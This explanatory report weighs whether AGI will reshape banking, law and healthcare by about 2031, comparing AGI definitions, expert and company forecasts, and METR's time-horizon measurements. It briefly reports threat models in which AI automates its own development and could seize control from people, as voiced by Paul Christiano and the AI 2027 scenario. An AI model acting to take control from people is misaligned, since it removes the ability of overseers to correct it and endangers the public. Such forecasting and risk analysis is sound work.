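# Will artificial general intelligence reshape banking, law and healthcare within two to five years?

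## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, such as reading, calculating, drafting, planning and advising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, still lists it as hypothetical. The term dates from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, in which Mark Gubrud used it for machines that could do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Several companies now openly aim to build AGI. Some AI developers, investors and forecasters expect it within two to five years, and some of them name banking, law and healthcare among the first sectors it will change.

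"Two to five years" needs a starting point. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, used the phrase in an April 2025 talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported by the Darden School of Business (2025). He described three scenarios. In the mildest, generative AI raises productivity modestly, much as the internet did. In the second, AGI arrives gradually over 10 to 20 years, and in the fastest, it arrives in two to five. Korinek thought the fastest was probably closest to what the leading AI companies were predicting. Counted from his talk, the window runs from spring 2027 to spring 2030. Counted from December 2026, it runs from December 2028 to December 2031. The later pair of dates must stay fixed for the claim to be testable, because a window that keeps moving forward can never be proved wrong.

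### Three dates that the claim runs together

Suppose that in 2029 a developer has an AI system that decides mortgage applications as soundly as an experienced underwriter, the bank employee who judges whether a loan is safe to make. The system reads an applicant's payslips, tax returns and credit record, and checks the valuation of the house. That is the capability date, when a system able to do the work exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, but has not yet affected anyone's mortgage.

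A bank then has to buy access, test the system on old loans whose outcomes it knows, connect it to its own records, satisfy its supervisors, and decide who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. In this invented case, the large banks let the system decide ordinary applications from 2031. That is the deployment date, when institutions in a sector use such a system for real work at scale. Their customers may hear back in minutes, but the lending market could still look much the same, because smaller lenders keep their underwriters and the large banks don't pass on their savings. The sector-change date is when statisticians can first detect fewer underwriters per loan, cheaper loans, or approvals for people whom lenders used to refuse. If that happens in 2034, the capability has arrived inside the window, but the change in the sector has missed it by about three years.

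In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish nearly the same stages: the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. Language models drafted most of the text and RAND staff checked it, so the report is more useful as an overview of the debate than as an authority on any single fact. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. They add that the gaps between stages are not necessarily fixed, because cloud services can distribute software almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help install itself.

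For AGI to reshape these sectors by December 2031, it would have to exist early enough to be deployed and for its effects to show. If those two delays total three years, AGI would have to exist by December 2028, the start of the window. If they total five years, it would have to exist by December 2026. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, banks, courts and hospitals would have to change measurably within twelve months for the claim to be true.

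### Which AGI?

People assessing similar AI systems disagree on whether AGI has already arrived, and much of the disagreement is about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Korinek said in April 2025 that in some sense it had arrived, subject to limits on how much text a model can take in at once. In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

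Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he used similar words at a summit in New Delhi, referring to the "full range of cognitive abilities" that people possess, and proposed a check he named the "Einstein Test". On this definition, a system that lacks even one of these capabilities is not AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis still sees several missing, including learning from new experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. A system that fails his test could still handle most of a bank's loan files, since that work seldom requires exceptional ability.

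Legg uses a scale that starts with "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his test. The system must first pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for a task that it fails, with full access to its inner details, and it counts as AGI if they find none. In an earlier interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explained that no list of human abilities can ever be complete, so the best available evidence is that determined people have looked for a gap and found none.

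Most people, though, cannot draft a merger agreement or read a mammogram, so a system could be minimal AGI in Legg's sense and still fall short of a junior lawyer or a radiologist. Such a system would first affect bank call centres and hospital appointments desks.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, defines AGI by the jobs it can do. Forbes India reported in February 2026 that he counts AI as AGI when it can do "80 percent of all jobs which have economic value", and his examples include farm workers, assembly-line workers, doctors and accountants. AGI in this sense needs capable robots, or something like them, and would affect a hospital's wards as well as its offices. The definition doesn't specify which fifth of jobs AI might still be unable to do, so in principle that fifth could include all judges and surgeons. It also covers what AI *can* do rather than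 how widely it is used, and Khosla expects politics, more than technical capability, to determine what each country adopts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, needed a definition tight enough to forecast against. Paraphrases of it vary, the institute's own footnote included, so the exact terms matter. In the main text of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

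- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The yardstick is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Of the four definitions, this one bears most directly on a bank, a court or a hospital. It covers occupations such as loan officer, solicitor and medical coder, compares the machine with someone good at the job, and excludes a model available only inside a laboratory. But it has some odd consequences. Because the first condition covers *every* non-physical occupation, AI could transform banking years before it counted as AGI, if there were a single other occupation it couldn't yet do. Because of the fivefold allowance, AGI could be on sale at a price that gives a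 bank no reason to replace anybody, unless speed is worth the difference. The remaining 10% of tasks may include the ones that matter most in a courtroom. Nursing and surgery fall outside the definition because they are physical occupations.

*AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a similar definition: AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last for months. Its list of work that such a system could automate includes legal analysis, finance, and clinical diagnosis and advising, so this definition also covers all three sectors. The briefing also gives some looser definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual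 growth in world output, but a company could earn those profits without any change in how courts or clinics work.

Small differences in wording have large effects on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date given by AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The answers are 69 years apart, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Sarma and colleagues also report that participants in wargames held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how long they thought they had.

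### What counts as a reshaped sector

"Reshape" is vaguer still than "AGI". Four kinds of change are open to measurement, and each looks somewhat different in the three sectors.

| Kind of change | Banking | Law | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by AI | Share of loan files that AI assesses | Share of contract reviews and first drafts that AI produces | Share of scans that AI reads and of clinical notes that it writes |
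| Employment | Underwriters per thousand loans | Junior lawyers hired each year | Staff hours per patient |
| Price and access | Cost of a loan; approvals for people whom lenders used to refuse | Fee for a will; share of litigants who have no help | Cost of a consultation; waiting times |
| Decision-making authority | Whether AI may refuse a loan without an employee's approval | Whether AI may decide a small claim without a judge | Whether AI may prescribe without a clinician |

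Tasks, access, employment and authority can change independently. If AI writes all of a hospital's clinical notes and the doctors use the spare hours to see more patients, tasks and access change but employment does not. A law firm may finish its research in a tenth of the time and still charge the same. Authority could well be the slowest to change, since that often requires changing the law, while an institution can simply buy a new tool. Many institutions will keep a "human in the loop", meaning that people review and approve the system's actions before they take effect. How much authority this preserves for people depends on whether the reviewers have the time and knowledge to say no. Exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, but they don't measure any of these four changes.

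Nothing in the table requires AGI. The mortgage system needs to be good at mortgages, not at unrelated tasks such as composing music. Sarma and colleagues expect that economically useful capability may well come before general autonomy, and that AI may remain exceptional in some domains while it struggles in others. A bank could therefore look very different in 2031 without AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on how and where people deploy it. This means a court could look the same in 2031 even if AGI exists by then.

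Read strictly, the claim is true only if AGI exists within the window and causes measurable change in all three sectors within that time. A looser version, that AI of some kind will measurably change the three sectors by the end of 2031, is far easier to satisfy and could be true even if nobody ever builds AGI. There is so much evidence for the looser version that readers can easily mistake it for evidence of the strict one.

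### Terms for measuring and forecasting AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training, and the boundary moves as the technology advances. Hassabis wants a standards body to identify "Frontier-class" models by their test scores and to update the thresholds regularly. If a hospital takes two years to approve a model, the model is unlikely to still be at the frontier when the hospital starts using it.

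An agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot can explain how mortgages work, whereas an agent could collect the applicant's documents, request the credit record, fill in the file and flag what is missing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely accepted definition of the term, so two companies that report using "agents" may be describing quite different software. The paper works with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

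A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which lets researchers compare models. Scores can mislead if the model's training data included the test questions. Even without this problem, benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". A high score on a set of legal questions is therefore some evidence about the capability date but very little about the other two.

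Forecasts of AGI usually come as medians. A person's median date is the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive, and a panel's median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey's forecast of when this will happen is conditional, meaning that it applies only if the panel does agree by then. Its median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

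The chances are lower without the "if". Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), though these figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. On the same arithmetic, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the years by which the experts put the conditional chance at 50% and 75%. These are also the chances that a majority will agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after the system itself exists.

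## Who expects AGI within two to five years, and who does not?

The shortest forecasts come mostly from people who run AI companies or study them closely. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis put AGI two to three years away in October 2026. A month later, Inc. Russia reported that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

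The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published the most detailed of the forecasts that expect AGI soon. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest dates for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

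Surveys and forecasting platforms mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish on AI, and Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

| Forecaster | Date stated | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
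| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years, so January 2027 to January 2028 | – |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | – |
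| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so October 2028 to October 2029 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | – |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2042 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI on the institute's definition | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
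| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI on the institute's definition | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

If Hassabis's dates are right, banks, courts and hospitals would have roughly two to three years to adopt the technology and change measurably by December 2031. It is unclear how much his estimate has changed. The *Wall Street Journal* profile that Kanchwala summarises gives his estimate earlier in 2026 as three to five years, but other outlets cite longer ones. His standard for AGI is demanding. In his Einstein Test, developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

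That is much closer to Legg's "full AGI" than to the minimal kind. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something similar by October 2029. The two men co-founded DeepMind and presumably see the same unreleased models, but they still expect different dates.

Inc. Russia reported Legg's revision alongside several scientific results in late November. The most famous was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem since 1859, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. Such a proof shows extraordinary depth in one field, but minimal AGI requires breadth, and an AI system could prove great theorems while still failing at some ordinary office task.

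Amodei's forecast will be the first that can be checked, since his two years end in January 2027. The annual *State of AI Report* also refers to "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI, so nobody could check whether it was right. The forecast dates for the two Metaculus questions are about four years apart because the second question is harder and includes a robotics test. The median date for that question falls ten months after the window ends.

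Two of the best-known sceptics object more to how AI is being built than to any particular year. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, because a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that these models are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data. He called the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026). If either man is right, the companies will need a further breakthrough, and its date can't be predicted from trend lines.

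### How the AI Futures dates moved

The AI Futures group has moved its dates later and then earlier in about a year. *AI 2027* describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arriving in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, has said that the team's own timelines were already longer than that when they published it. At the end of December 2025, the group released a new model with later dates. The Independent reported in January that the group now expected fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo's own estimate was "around 2030". In April the group moved its dates earlier, so those figures are out of date.

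Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone at that time was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

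Part of the change came from new data. METR had revised its measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and the newest models were keeping up the fast growth seen since 2024. The rest came from Kokotajlo's judgement about what an Automated Coder requires. He had assumed that it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the requirement to one year. If time horizons double every four months, as he now estimates, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

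The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, mainly changed the group's modelling, but it also moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

The large jump came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the research has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4%. All of them now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast has moved about three years earlier in under three months.

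They reach similar dates by several methods:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model, and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

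This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods start from data about one company. The central estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues use for May, so the low estimate implies hardly any acceleration since then. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they describe their explanation of the model's failure as highly preliminary.

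Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the group moved in the right direction but a little too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

The group's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though the group itself is calling for a slowdown. If companies or governments agree to one, SAR could arrive years later without proving the forecast wrong. Anyone planning around these dates would need to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

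### How much of the gap comes from the questions

SAR is a much narrower milestone than AGI, so someone could expect SAR in 2027 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction. TED-AI, however, is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute means by AGI. It is somewhat harder because it must beat top experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile, but easier because it has no cost limit. These differences in definition can't explain the gap between the forecasts. AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, while the institute's experts give only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after accounting for the possibility that it never arrives this century.

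Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of a question can shift researchers' answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Between two surveys only a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' more recent median of 2042 is therefore not clearly different from 2047. Surveys of this kind are good evidence that researchers now expect these advances sooner, but they offer little support for any particular year.

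The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble wording its questions. One described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and gave respondents no way to reject all three. On the page for *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's expert panel, readers discuss an error in how the institute had framed a question asking panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement. The institute revised its report in response. The AGI question also depends on the panel's later agreement, which may come after the capability arrives.

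The median also doesn't show how much the experts differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the same panel's forecasts on a wide range of questions. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions, but a planner would be mistaken to treat 2050 as the experts' settled view.

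Some of the forecasts are old. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024, before almost all the models now in use existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in spring 2026, months before METR's report on Anthropic, and may give earlier dates next time. But timing explains only part of the gap. In January 2026, when the AI Futures dates were furthest in the future, the group's model still predicted superintelligence in 2034, 16 years before the panel's median for AGI.

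### What each group knows and stands to gain

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, including how well their unreleased models perform. But they also need investors, staff and political goodwill, which are easier to get if AGI seems close. They have reason to predict AGI soon whether or not their internal evidence supports it, so the prediction alone is weak evidence. It still deserves some weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while superforecasters were much too cautious.

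Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that METR's findings should have surprised nobody because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same about their own progress. In his view, people who changed their minds in November should have listened to the companies earlier. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had dismissed the companies' statements as marketing.

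Evidence from inside the AI companies is mixed, however. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own figures about a week after the AI Futures update, and that they showed only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to conclude that AI completes much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmark trends suggest. Anthropic had its most important evidence redacted from METR's report, saying competitors could use it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is moving faster than OpenAI or whether the two measurements differ for some other reason.

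METR takes no money from AI companies, which gives its estimates more weight than a company's own, but it can investigate a company only with that company's permission. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the Anthropic study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Such ties could bias its conclusions in either direction, since staff might avoid embarrassing friends or might be influenced by people who believe that AGI is imminent.

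The people who worry most about AGI know one another well. Mother Jones quotes alarmed statements from Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and notes that Christiano and Cotra are married. The three have read the same reports and discussed them with many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Groups that forecast AGI also tend to attract people with short timelines, because someone who thinks it is fifty years away has little reason to join. These people may still be right, but the number of worried specialists is a poor guide to the probability that AGI will arrive soon.

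Financial interest is a poor explanation for Christiano's view. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two and thinks developers should probably slow down now, which would be unlikely to help OpenAI's revenue. He is most concerned that AI systems could seize control from people, and he sees a high risk of this within three years. He also says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply a figure for that risk, so any percentage is one person's opinion. His lectures are best treated as the judgement of a well-informed person.

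Academic experts and superforecasters generally have less to gain from predicting an early date. Superforecasters have also shown skill at prediction, although mostly in geopolitics, where quantities rarely double several times a year. Both groups usually see only what companies publish, so they may miss recent changes. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof of the hypothesis produced with Claude has passed the main technical checks by a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though the institute that awards the prize has not yet accepted it. If the proof stands, the panel was far too cautious about mathematics,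 which is some reason to suspect that its AGI date is too late as well.

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, unlike surveys, but its forecasters are volunteers interested enough in AI to follow it. Sceptics also have a stake in the debate. LeCun has founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, and would benefit if investors lost confidence in language models. Marcus has a public reputation as a critic of language models.

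Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Secret information and money cannot explain these differences, so they must come from disagreement about how AI progress works.

### From AI research to other professions

One such disagreement bears directly on banking, law and healthcare. In the AI Futures model, a SAR would rapidly improve its successors, and TED-AI would follow soon afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines dispute this step. They think that an AI that excels at AI research could still be held up by things outside that field, such as the difficulty of collecting data about other kinds of work. Tadepalli thinks METR's report should not change the mind of anyone who already doubted the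 step, because it measures progress in AI research alone. He has not settled on a view of the bottleneck himself.

AI research is unusually easy to automate in some respects. A program runs or crashes, many experiments finish within hours, and the company owns all the data. A bank may wait years to learn whether a mortgage was a good risk. Lawyers can disagree indefinitely about whether a judge decided a case correctly, and hospitals can't freely share patients' records with a developer. If skill in these professions depends on this kind of feedback, AI research could advance quickly for several years after a SAR in 2027 while the rest of white-collar work changes much more slowly.

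AI Futures could reply that a SAR might discover training methods that need far less data from each profession, as a new graduate learns a job from a few months of examples. Mowshowitz also expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick, because each generation of AI would help build the next. The November figures from METR and OpenAI can't settle this, because they concern the speed of AI research, not whether the resulting systems could do the job of a banker, lawyer or doctor.

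## What evidence suggests that AGI could come this soon?

Arguments that AGI could come soon rest mainly on two findings. The length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months for years, and AI now seems to be speeding up the research that produces better AI. Both findings come largely from METR and concern software and AI research much more than banking, law or healthcare.

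### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor basis for long-range forecasts because models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). They ranged from spotting a suspicious file, which takes seconds, to speeding up code for graphics chips, which takes about eight hours.

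The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty.
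4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A horizon of 16 hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks in METR's suite that take a person 16 hours. The AI itself may finish them in minutes. It does not mean that the AI can do everything a person can do in 16 hours.

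Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Infobae gives the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Marcus discusses the one for Claude Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
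| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | At least 16 hours |

METR's 2025 paper estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its task suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, an average of a little under five months per doubling.

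The most recent estimates are also the least certain. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview did better still, but METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with that suite, so the 16 hours reported for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

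In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### Extending the trend

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the horizon after *t* months is

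h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting horizon and *d* is the doubling time in months. To find when the horizon reaches some target *H*, the formula becomes t = d × log₂(H/h₀).

A working year is about 2,000 hours. To reach that from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, or just under seven doublings. If it doubles every four months, this takes about 28 months, until July 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it takes about 49 months, until April 2030. Both dates leave institutions some time to act before December 2031, though the later one leaves only 20 months.

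METR made a similar calculation in 2025 and projected that horizons would reach 167 hours, a working month, between late 2028 and early 2031. From the March 2026 reading, that target is 3.4 doublings away, so horizons would reach it in spring 2027 at the recent growth rate or in early 2028 at the old, slower rate. Both dates are earlier than METR projected. Individual forecasters have also been surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, and Mythos Preview had passed the lower figure by March.

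The doubling time matters much more here than the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Such errors could plausibly make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings and would move the dates above by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias. If METR recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR estimated.

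### How reliable is reliable enough?

Marcus objects that the 50% success threshold is arbitrary and that METR publishes no results at 95% or 99%, which are closer to the reliability most employers need. No bank, for example, would let an AI system decide mortgages if it got half of them wrong.

METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about 4 hours, a quarter of the 50% figure. Those two figures give a β of 1 in the formula, which means the model would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. These estimates are rough because they extend the curve into a range that METR hasn't tested and treat the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, when 16 hours is only a lower bound.

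On the same assumptions, moving from 50% to 99% reliability at any task length takes about 6.6 doublings, or 27 months with the fast doubling time and 46 months with the slow one. AI would reach 99% reliability on a full day's work in early 2028 with the fast doubling time or mid-2029 with the slow one, and on a year's work in September 2030 or early 2034. Reviewing a loan file or a contract takes closer to a day than a year, so the need for reliability doesn't by itself delay these tasks beyond the two-to-five-year period. It does make the timing much tighter for long professional projects.

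People fail at these tasks too. METR uses only successful human attempts to estimate how long a task takes, and ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for the failed ones would raise AI's time horizons by 28–47%. A bank could also have an employee check the system's work, as it does with junior staff, so the system wouldn't need to succeed 99% of the time on its own.

### Tidy tests and messy work

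METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways they differ from real jobs. A computer can score every task. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few. But a lawyer negotiates against another lawyer, a hospital has limited beds, and a nurse can't take back a wrong dose. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

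Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace professional workers. That conclusion goes too far, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the rate of growth is fairly robust to timing errors. The difference between the tasks and real work is a more serious problem, because no reanalysis of the same tasks can remove it.

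The November update offers some direct evidence on this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and coding. It is less suited to choosing a research direction or judging whether a patient's vague symptoms need a scan.

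Reinforcement learning is also a reason to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the slowdown will probably come in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power on a technique can quickly increase that tenfold, but one that already uses half can't. Even with this slowdown, the paper still forecasts AGI in about three years.

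### A second measure of progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a measure that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so researchers can compare models over time even after older tests become too easy. A score doesn't correspond to hours of work, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

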